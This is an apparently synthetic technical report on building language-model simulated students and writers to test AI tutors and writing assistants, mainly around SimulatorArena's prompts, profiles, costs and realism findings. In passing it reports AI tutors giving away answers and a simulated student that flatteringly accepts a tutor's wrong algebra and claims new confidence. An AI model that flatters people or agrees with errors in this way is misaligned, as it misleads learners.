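# Simulated students and writers for testing AI tutors and writing assistants

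## What simulated users are and why tutors and writing assistants are tested with them

A simulated user is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Researchers use simulated users to test assistants whose work takes more than one exchange. The model might play a student stuck on an algebra problem or someone with a letter to write. The assistant responds as it would to a person and gets a score at the end. The method comes from work on spoken dialogue systems in the 2000s and from older computer models of learners. Language models began to replace earlier kinds of simulated users around 2023.

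In an example from *SafeTutors* by Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of the harm that AI tutors can do to learning, a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 asks the tutor, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor tells the student to substitute 2 for x and check the result. A poor one replies that x = 5 and writes out a clear, correct derivation, which leaves the student with nothing to do. A single question and answer can catch that tutor, but it takes a longer conversation to catch one that opens with a good question and then repeats the same explanation when the student writes "I still don't get it". *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers configured themselves, lists this repetition among its types of failure.

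Across the eleven models that Hazra and colleagues tested, the average rate of pedagogical failure was 17.7% in single exchanges and 77.8% in longer conversations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the student messages in the longer conversations are designed to push the tutor progressively harder towards a mistake. *MMTutorBench* (2025) found a smaller effect of the same kind. Between the second and third turns, tutors' scores for insight into the student's problem rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91, while their scores for holding back the answer halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. In contrast, when *TutorCaseBench* (2026) regenerated part of its dialogues with four and with eight turns instead of the usual six, overall success barely changed (45.8%, 46.6% and 46.8%), nor did the ranking of the tutors. Whether extra turns make a test harder therefore depends on what the student says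 in them.

Many tests of tutors don't include a student who responds to what the tutor says. TutorBench, according to the comparison in *SIT-Eval* (2026), is a static set of 1,490 prompts. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) gives the tutor a recorded conversation that ends in a student's mistake, and scores only the tutor's next reply. Other benchmarks write several user messages in advance and send them regardless of what the assistant says. A scripted second message such as "ok, I got 11" makes sense if the tutor has just asked the student to try x = 2, but not if it has just announced the answer. *ConDABench* (2025) describes the same difficulty for assistants that analyse data. Given one query, an assistant may answer at once and state its assumptions, ask how to clean the data, or ask what counts as "low-budget". All of these are reasonable, so the test has to be able to continue from any of them.

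Logs of real conversations do not help here either. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, an essay on recent methods, points out that a log records how a user replied to the message the assistant sent, not how that user would have replied to a clarifying question.

People can reply to anything, but they are expensive and hard to bring back for a second round. In *SimulatorArena* by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), the fullest comparison so far of simulated and real users in tutoring and writing, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a crowd worker and $0.09 with a profiled simulator. A writing conversation cost $6.50 and $0.10. Simulation can also put the same student, in the same state of confusion, in front of different tutors, which no human study can do cleanly. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) call this the main attraction of simulation in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*,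 though only 14 of the 88 tutoring studies they coded used a simulated student.

### The three roles and the loop

The test has three roles. The simulated user writes the user's messages, the assistant is the system under test, and the rater scores the assistant afterwards. Dou and colleagues write the simulated user's part as a formula, which in plain notation is:

uₜ ~ U( · | I, S, Hₜ₋₁ )

Here uₜ is the user's message at turn t and U is the simulator. I is the user information, which for a student is the maths problem and what the student understands of it, and for a letter writer is the recipient and what the writer wants to tell them. S is the message style, which covers how the user writes (spelling, punctuation, notation) and how the user behaves in conversation (short answers, frequent requests for examples). Hₜ₋₁ is the history of all messages from both sides up to and including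 the previous turn. The sign ~ means "is drawn from". The simulator assigns probabilities to possible messages and samples one, so the same inputs can produce different messages on different runs.

The assistant's reply has the same form:

aₜ ~ A( · | J, Hₜ₋₁, uₜ )

where A is the assistant and J is whatever information the assistant has. The pair (uₜ, aₜ) then joins the history and the loop starts again.

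The earlier equation illustrates this. Let I contain the problem and a note that the student can substitute numbers but does not know how to undo two operations in a row, and let S specify short messages without formal notation. The simulator opens with "is it 2?" If the tutor asks the student to try 2 in the equation, that request becomes part of the history, and a plausible next message is "i get 11, so no". If the tutor gives the full derivation instead, a plausible next message is "oh ok thanks", which ends the conversation. I and S are the same in both cases, so the replies differ because of the history, which a list of pre-written messages leaves out.

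When the conversation ends, the rater, which may be another language model or a simple metric, scores either the whole history or something extracted from it, such as the student's final answer or the finished letter. In some set-ups, the simulator is also the rater. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a travel-planning experiment in which the simulated user graded every step the assistant took on a five-point scale, and the grades determined when the simulated user ran out of patience. If the rater is separate, researchers can test it on conversations with real users to find out whether the rater or the simulator caused a wrong score.

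### What each side knows

A simulated conversation tests very little unless the simulated user and the AI know different things, which Dou and colleagues call information asymmetry. If a simulated writer's first message gave every fact and specified the tone, length and sign-off, a capable assistant would write the letter at once, and the test would consist of a single prompt. Similarly, a tutor that could read the note about what the student does not understand would not have to find that out, which is a good part of a tutor's work.

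*PersonaChatBench* by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tests 20 current-generation models in six domains, including maths tutoring, and specifies what information the assistant and the simulator each receive. The assistant receives the public task description, any tools it may use and the conversation so far. The simulator receives a private card describing the user, which the assistant never sees, and the facts that this user is allowed to disclose. It has no access to reference answers, hidden tests, grading rubrics or the judge's feedback.

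According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, the two studies it examines also gave their simulators a reference answer. This may do little harm when the simulated user is planning a trip. But putting the answer in a simulated student's prompt makes competence leakage more likely, where the student shows knowledge or reasoning that its profile rules out. Removing the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the model can often work it out.

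In tutoring, the assistant has the knowledge the student needs, while in writing, the assistant relies on the user to know who a letter is for, what happened and how warm it should sound. This creates opposite problems for whoever builds the simulator. A language model playing a struggling student has to act as though it cannot do mathematics that it can do. A model playing someone writing up a grandmother's biscuit recipe has no such recipe to draw on, and will invent the details unless the prompt supplies them.

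Tutors and writing assistants also have different standards for success. A writing assistant has done well if it produces the right letter after two messages, but a tutor that produces the right solution that quickly has probably failed. Adak and colleagues cite work in which tutors tuned to give direct answers scored high on task success and low on teaching quality. Tutors also no longer differ much in their ability to solve the problem. In PersonaChatBench, where the maths score depends on whether the tutor's final solution is correct and validly reasoned, the 20 models scored between 80.7 and 98.7 out of 100, with seven above 95. This score provides almost no information about whether the student made progress.

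### From agendas to language models

Early statistical simulators were crude. One reviewed in *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) predicted the user's next move only from the system's last move, so the simulated user had no memory and soon stopped making sense. The design that lasted came from Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). They were building a telephone-style guide to bars, hotels and restaurants, which had to learn from around ten thousand dialogues, more than anyone could record without a working system.

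Their simulated user had a goal and an agenda. The goal listed constraints (a bar, central, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda was a stack of things still to say, with the most urgent on top and "goodbye" at the bottom. At each turn the simulator took one or a few items off the top, and the system's replies could add new ones. When the system misheard and offered a wine bar, the simulator put a correction on top of the stack, and its next message was "No, beer please!" The researchers set the few probabilities behind these moves by hand. They then tested the trained system with 40 people, and it found a suitable venue in 145 of 160 dialogues.

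Later writers often call this design "rule-based", as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do in *MUSE*. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects that it is a probabilistic framework, and the 2007 equations support that objection. The design already contained much of the present method. The user's goal was hidden from the system, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes of a later version. The 2007 work mainly used simulation to train a system, while *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) used an agenda to test finished ones. But agendas could not handle tasks beyond bookings and recommendations. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) calls them infeasible for more complex tasks that have no explicit agenda, and a student who does not know what is wrong has no stack of requests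 to work through.

In education, *Two Pseudo-Students* (VanLehn, 1990) proposed testing lessons on programs that learn before giving the lessons to children. One of these programs, Sierra, learned subtraction from the worked examples in two American textbooks and reproduced between 52% and 85% of the systematic errors of 1,147 pupils, depending on how the errors are counted. VanLehn added that no one would trust such a program's advice without careful validation against human students. Sierra did not process natural language, so a tutor could not have talked to it.

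Language models removed that obstacle, and in the first uses the teacher was a human. In *GPTeach* (Markel, Opferman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 played two students at once so that novice teaching assistants could practise holding office hours. The prompt for one student, Claire, described a first-year retaking introductory programming after failing it, "extremely panicked, worried, and confused". *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated student to collect tutoring dialogues. The model received a word problem, a typical wrong solution and a student profile, and 91 experienced teachers tutored it in nearly 3,000 conversations. The same paper also replaced the teacher with a model and compared how often the simulated student reached the solution with how often the tutor gave it away. Today's tests work the same way on a larger scale. Such a test was needed because,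 in a separate human evaluation, ChatGPT of that year gave the solution away 66% of the time when asked to tutor.

A simulator that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes four uses of simulated learners, including testing alternative ways of teaching and acting as a pupil for real students to teach, and discusses how to check each one separately.

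Builders now have three main techniques. Prompting gives an existing model written instructions to act as the user, without changing the model. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on real users' messages, so it learns to predict what a user would write next. Reinforcement learning has the model produce messages or whole conversations and adjusts it towards those that score highly. SimulatorArena used prompting, with GPT-4o as its main simulator, while Liu and colleagues combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Simulators can also be used to train assistants, which makes it more important to get them right.

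### Realism and rating agreement

In this report, realism means how closely a simulator behaves like a person, and rating agreement means how closely the scores it leads to match the scores people would give. Dou and colleagues measured both and found that the simulators whose messages most resembled real ones were not always those whose ratings agreed best with people's.

A simulated student who is too polite to every tutor by the same amount sounds unrealistic but may still rank the tutors correctly. Another may make convincing typos but understand every explanation, good or bad, and so fail to show which tutor explains better. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) nevertheless argues that the validity of a simulated test depends on realism. It adds that judges who read dialogues one at a time can miss problems with the whole set, because each dialogue may look plausible even when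 the mix of behaviour is unlike that of real users.

Most of the evidence on whether simulated users produce accurate scores comes from tests of agents that carry out tasks with tools, and it gives reason for caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were so cooperative that agents succeeded more often with them than with humans. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest, where agents working with real people in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time. Because this error changes direction with difficulty, no single correction can remove it, which makes it worse than a constant error.

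*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) separates two aspects of a simulator's realism, how often it objects and how much that rate changes when the assistant behaves differently. The rate changed far less for the paper's main GPT simulator than for real users when the assistant challenged them. That simulator tended to restate its request instead, although another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. For testing tutors, the change matters more than the average, because a simulated student who objects as often after a clear explanation as after a muddled one may match real students overall without showing which tutor explained better.

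## Collecting human conversations to compare with

The first step is to collect conversations in which real people talk to a tutor or a writing assistant. Dou and colleagues extracted user profiles from these reference conversations and later used the same conversations to check the simulators' realism and rating agreement. An unsuitable set therefore makes both the profiles and the check unreliable. If a company tests a tutor for twelve-year-olds with profiles taken from adults, the simulated students will behave like adults, and the check won't reveal the mistake because it compares them with the same adults.

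Ordinary chat logs rarely include what the user knew or wanted beforehand, or what the user thought of the assistant afterwards. SimulatorArena's procedure was designed to record both.

### How SimulatorArena collected its conversations

Dou and colleagues let workers choose their maths problem or writing topic because, they say, assigning one at random leads to shallow, generic conversations. For tutoring, workers chose from 1,000 problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The choices included only levels 3 to 5, because the basic arithmetic used in research with children would not have engaged adults. For writing, workers could choose from a list of topics for emails and letters, blog posts and creative writing, or propose their own.

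Workers then prepared for their tasks. Those who had chosen a maths problem gave the highest level of maths they had studied and said how they felt about the problem, with options such as being completely lost or not knowing where to start. They could also try a few steps on a scratch pad. For each document, GPT-4o wrote ten questions to help the worker plan it. Workers could delete questions or add new ones but had to answer at least six. In the paper's example, a worker preparing to negotiate a job offer notes that salary and time off matter most and that benefits are open to compromise, which gives the assistant something to find out.

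The worker then chatted with a randomly assigned assistant. In the writing task, a draft appeared beside the chat. GPT-4o mini updated the draft after every turn, regardless of which assistant the worker was talking to, so ratings of the document may partly reflect GPT-4o mini's editing. At the end, workers rated the conversation from 1 to 10. Workers in the tutoring task also submitted a solution, and those in the writing task also rated the finished document from 1 to 10.

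The 909 conversations included 450 in tutoring, averaging 7.8 turns, and 459 in writing, averaging 6.9 turns. Most of the 107 crowdworkers did only one of the tasks. The nine assistants were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Phi-3, all from 2024 or earlier.

Dou and colleagues then dropped 23 tutoring conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution in its first reply, 17 of them with Phi-3 medium. This leaves some of the worst tutoring out of the comparison. In the remaining conversations, workers rated Phi-3 medium 5.67 on average, the second-lowest score, yet 78.8% of them submitted the correct answer, the highest share for any tutor. Its conversations were also the shortest, at 4.1 turns, so it probably still gave the answer away, but a little later.

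### What the conversations cost

The $5.33 for a human tutoring conversation may be too low, since the paper's appendix lists the pay per task as $7.50. For writing, both figures are $6.50. A simulated tutoring conversation with a plain role prompt cost 2 cents, the least of any simulated conversation. The most expensive, at 17 cents, was a writing conversation in which the simulator reasoned before each message and had to keep within a length range.

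These figures leave out most of the work. Annotation cost about $10,000, or $11 per conversation, including pilot studies, bonuses and Amazon's commission. Model calls for the whole study cost about $50,000, five times as much, and covered ten ways of prompting the simulator, trials of several models as simulators and raters, and a final benchmark of 18 assistants.

The simulator saves money later, when it is reused. The final benchmark tested each of the 18 assistants on 50 maths problems and 51 documents, for 1,818 conversations in all. At the paper's prices, these would have cost about $10,800 with people and less than $200 with profiled simulators. The savings from one benchmark of this size would roughly cover the cost of the human conversations, but not of the experiments that followed. A team that wants to test two versions of one tutor just once may do better to pay people.

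### How much people differ

Workers chose their own tasks, so some happened to take the same problem with the same tutor, or the same topic with the same writing assistant. Dou and colleagues compared these pairs.

| | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of users | 34 | 186 |
| Different ratings for the conversation | 85.3% | 78.5% |
| Ratings more than one point apart | 55.9% | 41.9% |

In 12 of the 34 tutoring pairs, one person reached the correct answer and the other did not. Of the writing pairs, 74.2% gave the finished documents different ratings.

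These gaps could arise because, for example, one worker marks more harshly, knows more maths or asked a better second question. Dou and colleagues take the spread as a reason to give each simulated user a detailed profile. But a profile can only help with stable differences, such as how much algebra someone knows, not with a lucky guess or a bad mood. To separate stable differences from temporary ones, the same person would have to do the same task twice, which is hard to arrange because people remember the problem.

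The spread limits how closely a simulator can be expected to reproduce one person. If a worker gave a tutor 9 and the simulated version of that worker leads to a 7, the gap is no larger than the gap in more than half of the tutoring pairs. A single conversation is therefore a poor test. Averages over many conversations are more informative, and Dou and colleagues rely mainly on averages for each tutor at each difficulty level, or each writing assistant on each type of document.

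Simulators should not be expected to reach a perfect score. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that students behave partly at random, so the best achievable score is below 100% by an unknown amount. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* offers a way to estimate the best achievable score for groups of users. Three separate groups of people did the same 165 customer-service tasks, and the researchers compared the groups on an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and survey ratings. People scored 92.7 against other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulator's shortfall is therefore about 17 points when measured from the human score, rather than the 24 points that separate it from 100.

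### Who the users are

SimulatorArena's users were paid adults in the United States, Great Britain or Australia, each with at least 1,000 completed tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk and an approval rate of 98% or more. The people in two other widely used conversation datasets are very different.

*PIIvot* (Zent, Smith and Woodhead, 2025) released the Question-Anchored Tutoring Dialogues, a set of 1,971 conversations between human tutors and 1,073 pupils on Eedi, a British maths platform. Scarlatos and colleagues describe the pupils as middle-school students. They were usually working on a lesson set by their teacher, and asked for help during a multiple-choice question whose wrong options each matched a common misconception. Their messages averaged 4.15 words, compared with 15.5 for the workers in SimulatorArena's tutoring task.

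Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) set no task for the conversations in *WildChat*. They offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their conversations, and collected just over a million between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of the opening requests were for help with writing and 6.1% for mathematical reasoning. About 59% of all conversations ended after a single exchange.

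The people who accepted the offer were not typical. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger release of WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's mix of tasks was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, who wrote more complex messages and used the assistant for more professional work. Much of the later data was the same template sent repeatedly rather than conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which trained a simulator on WildChat, removed almost a fifth of the English conversations as near-duplicates.

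All three sets also poorly represent users who give up early, who are among the users who matter most to a tutor. Zent and colleagues kept only conversations with at least 20 messages, seven or more of them from the pupil, and then selected for variety in the tutors' teaching moves. SimulatorArena removed low-quality submissions, and its workers were paid to finish. Both sets therefore largely miss the pupil who types "idk" twice and leaves. WildChat keeps its short conversations, but nobody knows whether those users left satisfied.

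### What carries over from one group to another

SimulatorArena is the only one of the three in which users rated AI assistants, so only it can test rating agreement directly. Its results are most relevant to adults who choose to study a problem or draft a document. They are much weaker evidence about pupils, who did not choose the problem and may only want to get back to the lesson. An adult stuck on a competition problem also makes different mistakes from a child who adds the denominators of two fractions.

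The Eedi conversations are better evidence of how pupils answer, hesitate and go wrong, but their tutors were human. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people wrote to human agents 14.5% more politely and formally than to AI assistants, and with better grammar. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adapt their wording to a partner's at similar rates whether the partner is a person or a model. These findings are compatible, because the second is about how far people pick up a partner's words rather than how polite they are overall. Pupils' misunderstandings about fractions should carry over from a human tutor to an AI one, but their tone and how readily they give up may not.

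WildChat is more useful for simulated writers than for simulated students. It shows how people phrase a first request and how little some of them explain. But it has no notes made before the chat, so researchers have to infer the user's goal from the conversation. A simulator built on it may also be too skilled at using chatbots to represent the average office worker.

### Choosing a reference set

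The people in the conversations should resemble the people who will use the assistant, and they should be talking to an AI. For a university tutor, StudyChat is a closer match than any of the three sets above. According to *PIVOT* (2026), it contains real students' exchanges with a chatbot in an undergraduate AI course. MathDial is the wrong choice because its students are simulated, although its teachers are human. The simulated students' messages average 37.9 words, about nine times as long as the Eedi pupils' messages.

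If no existing set of conversations fits, even a small new collection helps. With five assistants, 20 tasks and three people for each combination, it would have 300 conversations and cost about $3,300 at SimulatorArena's overall rate. Using three people per combination lets researchers measure how much users disagree with each other before comparing a simulator with them.

The assistants should also differ noticeably in quality. In SimulatorArena's writing task, seven of the nine assistants received average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and only the two Phi-3 models fell clearly below. Such a set can be used to test whether a simulator distinguishes bad writing assistants from good ones, but not whether it can rank the good ones, which is what a developer in late 2026 usually needs. An easy way to widen the range is to add a current model with deliberately poor instructions.

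Profiles need information from outside the conversation being tested. A profile extracted from that conversation, as in SimulatorArena, reveals part of what the simulator is meant to reproduce. On the Eedi data, Scarlatos and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reproduced a pupil's actual error 2.2% of the time with only basic instructions, and 18.7% of the time with a summary of the same conversation in its prompt. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, avoid the problem by writing each profile from a pupil's earlier answers and tutoring sessions, which they could do because their data, from 670 pupils, links each pupil's sessions over time. In a new collection, a short quiz before the chat would serve the same purpose.

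If the set will also be used to train or tune a simulator, each person's conversations should go entirely in either the training set or the test set, as Naous and colleagues did with WildChat. Otherwise the simulator may score well because it learned that person's habits in training.

Privacy restricts what a team can collect from children and share. Zent and colleagues replaced names and places with invented ones and removed the links between a pupil's sessions, because they could not obtain consent for the extra risk of identification. Without those links, profiles cannot be based on a pupil's earlier sessions. Automatic tools can remove most personal details but not all. The system behind *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), a newer open collection, found 97.7% of them in a test on 100 transcripts, so a person should still read the conversations before release.

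## Writing the role and the user profile

Once the reference conversations are ready, the next step is to write the prompts that make a general-purpose model act as a student or a writer. Dou and colleagues published all of their prompts. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as the simulator, which is now far behind the best models, but the prompts are still worth studying because the paper compares versions with different parts added.

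### The role prompt

GPT-4o plays the student, with one prompt for the first message and another for every later message. The tutor has not written anything yet when GPT-4o receives the first prompt, so it writes only an opening question that shows what the student understands and where the student is stuck. The second prompt adds the conversation so far, so it gets longer with each message. Neither prompt contains the solution to the problem.

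Dou and colleagues do not give a reason for every line, but most of the purposes are easy to infer.

| Instruction to the simulated student | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Have "a solid foundation in basic mathematics" but struggle with this problem | A student who needs help with 7 × 8, or one who solves the problem at once |
| Mistakes and misunderstandings are allowed | Flawless working from a model that knows the method |
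| Aim to learn how to solve the problem | A student who asks for the answer and leaves |
| Respond to the tutor's hints and show progress | The same question over and over, whatever the tutor writes |
| Do not restate the problem | A first message that copies out what the tutor already has |
| Do not ask for more problems afterwards | A conversation that runs on into new exercises |
| Write only the message, without commentary | Remarks about the role that the tutor would then read |

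The line that lets the student make mistakes doesn't specify any, so GPT-4o can follow the prompt without ever getting anything wrong. MathDial's simulated students, by contrast, started from a typical wrong solution. The goal of learning suits SimulatorArena's adults, who chose their problems, but if every simulated student has that goal, the test won't show how a tutor handles a pupil who just wants the answer.

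The instruction to show progress is the most doubtful one in a test of tutors, because progress is supposed to depend on the teaching. In one of the paper's example conversations, the problem is to count the ordered pairs of positive integers whose harmonic mean, 2xy/(x + y), is 20. The tutor, GPT-4 Turbo, made an algebra mistake and gave (x − 5)(y − 5) = 25 instead of (x − 10)(y − 10) = 100. The simulated student accepted this and worked out three pairs, (6, 30), (30, 6) and (10, 10), all of which have a harmonic mean of 10. In its next message, it thanked the tutor and said it felt much more confident. One conversation can't show that the progress instruction caused this, since language models tend to agree with people anyway. But a builder could easily change the instruction so that the student makes progress only when an explanation addresses what it doesn't understand.

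The simulated writer's prompt follows the same pattern but includes more information. It gives the type of document, its purpose, a length of 100 to 500 words, and the real worker's answers to the planning questions. The simulator may ask questions, give instructions, suggest changes and raise concerns. Both roles also have instructions about when to stop, and the writer has an instruction to share information gradually.

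### A private thought before each message

In a second version of the prompts, the simulator writes a thought before each message meant for the assistant. The simulated student's thought covers what the student understands, what is still unclear, what the tutor has just explained and whether the student could manage the next step. The simulated writer's thought covers how well the draft matches what the writer wanted and what to improve next. Chain-of-thought prompting, as this technique is called, often helps models with reasoning problems. Here it might help the simulator decide what the student does not know before writing the student's message.

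Adding the thought did not bring the length of the messages closer to that of real users' messages. In tutoring, the simulated messages averaged 87.6 words without the thought and 89.5 with it, compared with 15.5 for real users. In writing, the average rose from 77.5 words to 123.9, compared with 32.6 for real users. On the harmonic mean problem, the real user's first message was "Hello, what is the definition of harmonic mean?" The simulated student's first message stated the formula, described an attempt to set up an equation, and asked for both the right equation and a hint. Dou and colleagues attribute this style to the model's training as an assistant. The thought may add to the problem, because a model that has just written an analysis of the student's confusion can easily repeat it in the message.

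### What goes into a profile

To make the simulator write like a particular person, Dou and colleagues add a user profile to the version with a private thought. A full profile covers what the user knows or wants, how they write, and how they behave in conversation.

To profile a student, GPT-4o reads the worked solution and lists the concepts the problem requires, usually leaving out basic arithmetic. It then reads the real conversation and gives each concept one of four levels: knows well, partial understanding, struggling, or not introduced. The levels describe the student's understanding at the start of the conversation, so that the simulated student does not begin with what the real one learned during it. "Not introduced" means the concept never came up, so the simulator has to guess whether the student knows it.

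For a writer's profile, GPT-4o uses five conversations about each type of document to identify which preferences matter for that type, such as the greeting and sign-off style in an email. It then records only the preferences the writer stated, and lists facts separately from tone and style. The list of facts excludes anything the assistant contributed, so the simulated writer does not start with details the AI invented.

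The two parts about style consist of attributes, such as vocabulary for writing style and the user's response to corrections for interaction style. Each attribute has a question, which GPT-4o answers for each user in two or three sentences without quoting the user's messages.

Tutoring has 29 of these attributes, so a full style description runs to between 58 and 87 sentences. The average person in the tutoring task wrote only about 120 words in the whole conversation, so much of the description must rest on very little evidence, and some of it on none. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), the model that extracts the profile has to mark its confidence in each attribute as high, medium, low or not applicable. For example, it may guess a user's age group from slang, but has to mark the guess as low or medium confidence. Builders could use these labels to remove the least certain sentences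 before giving the description to the simulator.

### How the attributes were chosen

Dou and colleagues first wrote 11 attributes of writing style and 10 of interaction style. To find what was missing, they asked GPT-4o to compare 10 human conversations with the 10 matching conversations from the simulator that had a private thought but no profile, and to propose new attributes that separated the real users from the simulated ones. They gave GPT-4o only the users' messages when it was proposing attributes of writing style, but included the assistant's replies for interaction style. Each new attribute had to be observable in the conversation, apply to other users and not depend on the topic.

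Ten rounds produced more than 60 candidate attributes. GPT-4o then merged similar ones and removed those that belonged in the other category. The final lists had 12 writing and 17 interaction attributes for tutoring, and 15 and 13 for the writing task. The additions for tutoring include how often a student uses conjunctions, whether they work by trial and error, and whether they need several examples to grasp an idea. The writing task gained attributes for politeness and repeated requests for the same kind of change.

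This method takes little work and focuses on what the simulator gets wrong, but it finds only one simulator's faults. A newer model might write short messages without being told to and still accept every explanation, so the simulator's builders would need to repeat the comparison rather than copy the list.

In MUSE, Liu and colleagues refine each profile individually. A model extracts a first profile from a real conversation, and a simulator uses it to hold a new conversation with an assistant that follows the original assistant's approach. Another model lists the differences between the new conversation and the real one and rewrites the profile, and the cycle repeats. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the real text, fell about 6%, from 77.86 with profiles extracted in one pass to 73.12 with the refined ones.

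One of their examples is a lawyer who wanted scripts for promotional videos. The first profile gave the lawyer's occupation, goal and direct manner. After two rounds, the profile also included an instruction to criticise generic scripts and a five-stage plan for the conversation. The revised profile is more specific, but it is close to a summary of one conversation, and the plan may not suit an assistant that writes a good script at the first attempt. Some of the improvement may simply come from putting more of the original conversation into the prompt. The same objection applies, less strongly, to SimulatorArena's profiles. *HumanLM* (2026) instead based the profiles of 111 crowdworkers on their answers to a few open questions.

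### An example

Suppose a real student working on 3x + 5 = 20 sent the tutor these messages, among others: "is it 2", "i get 11 so no" and "do i take away the 5 or divide first". The second message shows that the student can substitute a number for x. The third shows some knowledge of how to undo addition and multiplication, but not of the order. With the role prompt shortened and reworded, the simulator's instructions might look like this:

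> You are playing a student who needs help from an AI tutor. Above all, be this particular student. You can put a number in place of x and check it (knows well). You have some idea that subtracting undoes adding and dividing undoes multiplying (partial understanding). You do not know which to undo first (struggling). You write in lower case, with little punctuation and no formal notation. You answer in a few words, often as a question. You try numbers rather than explain a method. You rarely ask for examples. The problem is 3x + 5 = 20, and the tutor can already see it. Here is the conversation so far. First think about what you understand and how you would put it, then write your next message in 1 to 10 words.

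If the tutor asks what to do first, a simulator without a profile might reply that it should subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15 and then divide by 3. With the style lines alone, it might write "take away 5?", which is shorter but still correct, because style lines change how a student expresses an idea without removing the idea. With the knowledge lines as well, it is more likely to write "divide by 3?", which gives the tutor a misunderstanding to address.

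The knowledge lines can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. Dou and colleagues include the line about a solid foundation in basic mathematics for every student, whatever the profile contains. This makes sense for adults attempting competition problems, but a builder simulating a twelve-year-old who can't solve 3x + 5 = 20 should rewrite or remove the line.

Another risk is that the simulator announces its profile, as in "i'm not very confident but is it divide?" The role prompt in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), written for simulated users of character chatbots, tells the simulator not to mention the profile, go through it item by item or copy its wording. The simulator may use the profile only for style, behaviour and deciding whether to continue, and must take all facts from the conversation. A simulated student could follow the same rules with little change, but a simulated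 writer needs facts that are not yet in the conversation, such as who the letter is for.

### Controlling length and restyling drafts

Message length was one of the clearest differences between people and simulators, so Dou and colleagues also tried setting it directly. They took the lengths of the shortest and longest messages in the real conversation, rounded the first down and the second up to a multiple of five, and put this range in the prompt several times. If a person's messages ran from 3 to 43 words, the simulated user had to write between 1 and 45 words, with the minimum raised from 0 because a message needs at least one word. They preferred a range because an exact number for each message would be too specific and hard to enforce.

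The table gives average words per user message and average turns per conversation. Rows three through eight all include the private thought.

| Prompt | Tutoring: words | Tutoring: turns | Writing: words | Writing: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 87.6 | 5.8 | 77.5 | 6.0 |
| Role and private thought | 89.5 | 7.3 | 123.9 | 8.8 |
| With length range | 21.4 | 9.7 | 30.5 | 11.9 |
| With knowledge or preferences | 96.9 | 9.9 | 137.5 | 8.5 |
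| With writing style | 51.4 | 7.5 | 83.4 | 7.0 |
| With interaction style | 23.5 | 8.2 | 41.7 | 7.5 |
| With full profile | 34.7 | 8.0 | 58.2 | 7.1 |
| With full profile and length range | 18.5 | 9.1 | 28.8 | 8.7 |
| Real users | 15.5 | 7.8 | 32.6 | 6.9 |

The length range brought messages close to human length but made conversations longer, especially in the writing task, where they grew from 8.8 turns to 11.9. A simulated writer who can't fit four requests into one message seems to send them one at a time. Describing the person's interaction style, including their usual message length, shortened tutoring messages almost as much as the range did and added fewer turns.

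A range also doesn't show how message lengths are distributed within it. A student who wrote seven messages of 3 words and one of 43 has the same range as one who wrote seven messages of 43 words and one of 3. Builders could add the median, or state that most messages are very short and one or two are longer.

In the two-stage method, the simulator drafts a message, and the model then revises it using a second prompt to fit the profile and the conversation. For the writing task, the second prompt also tells the model to apply only the elements of style that suit the moment, so that a user who sometimes jokes does not joke in every message. Separating the two jobs seems sensible, because the first prompt can cover what the student would think and the second how the student would type it. However, the paper's results tables do not include this method, and it needs two model calls for each message.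 The revision may also leave in too much knowledge, since a lost student would not write "factor by grouping" even in lower case.

### What simulators still miss

Dou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check whether each simulated conversation matched each attribute of its profile. The simulators most often failed to reproduce the person's use of conjunctions and mathematical notation in tutoring, and their grammar errors and sentence fragments in the writing task. GPT-4o also extracted the profiles and played the users, so these checks are not independent.

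The paper's examples show the same faults. A real worker who wanted a thank-you note for a colleague typed "I am writing a not to a colleague" and later asked the assistant to "make me seemed humbled by the experience". The simulator with that worker's full profile made no such slips. It used the word "heartfelt" in four of its six messages, and it asked for fewer than 300 words where the worker had asked for fewer than 200. On the harmonic mean problem, a simulated student wrote x and y in typesetting markup, while the real student just typed the letters. That simulator had only an interaction profile, which included no instruction to avoid the markup.

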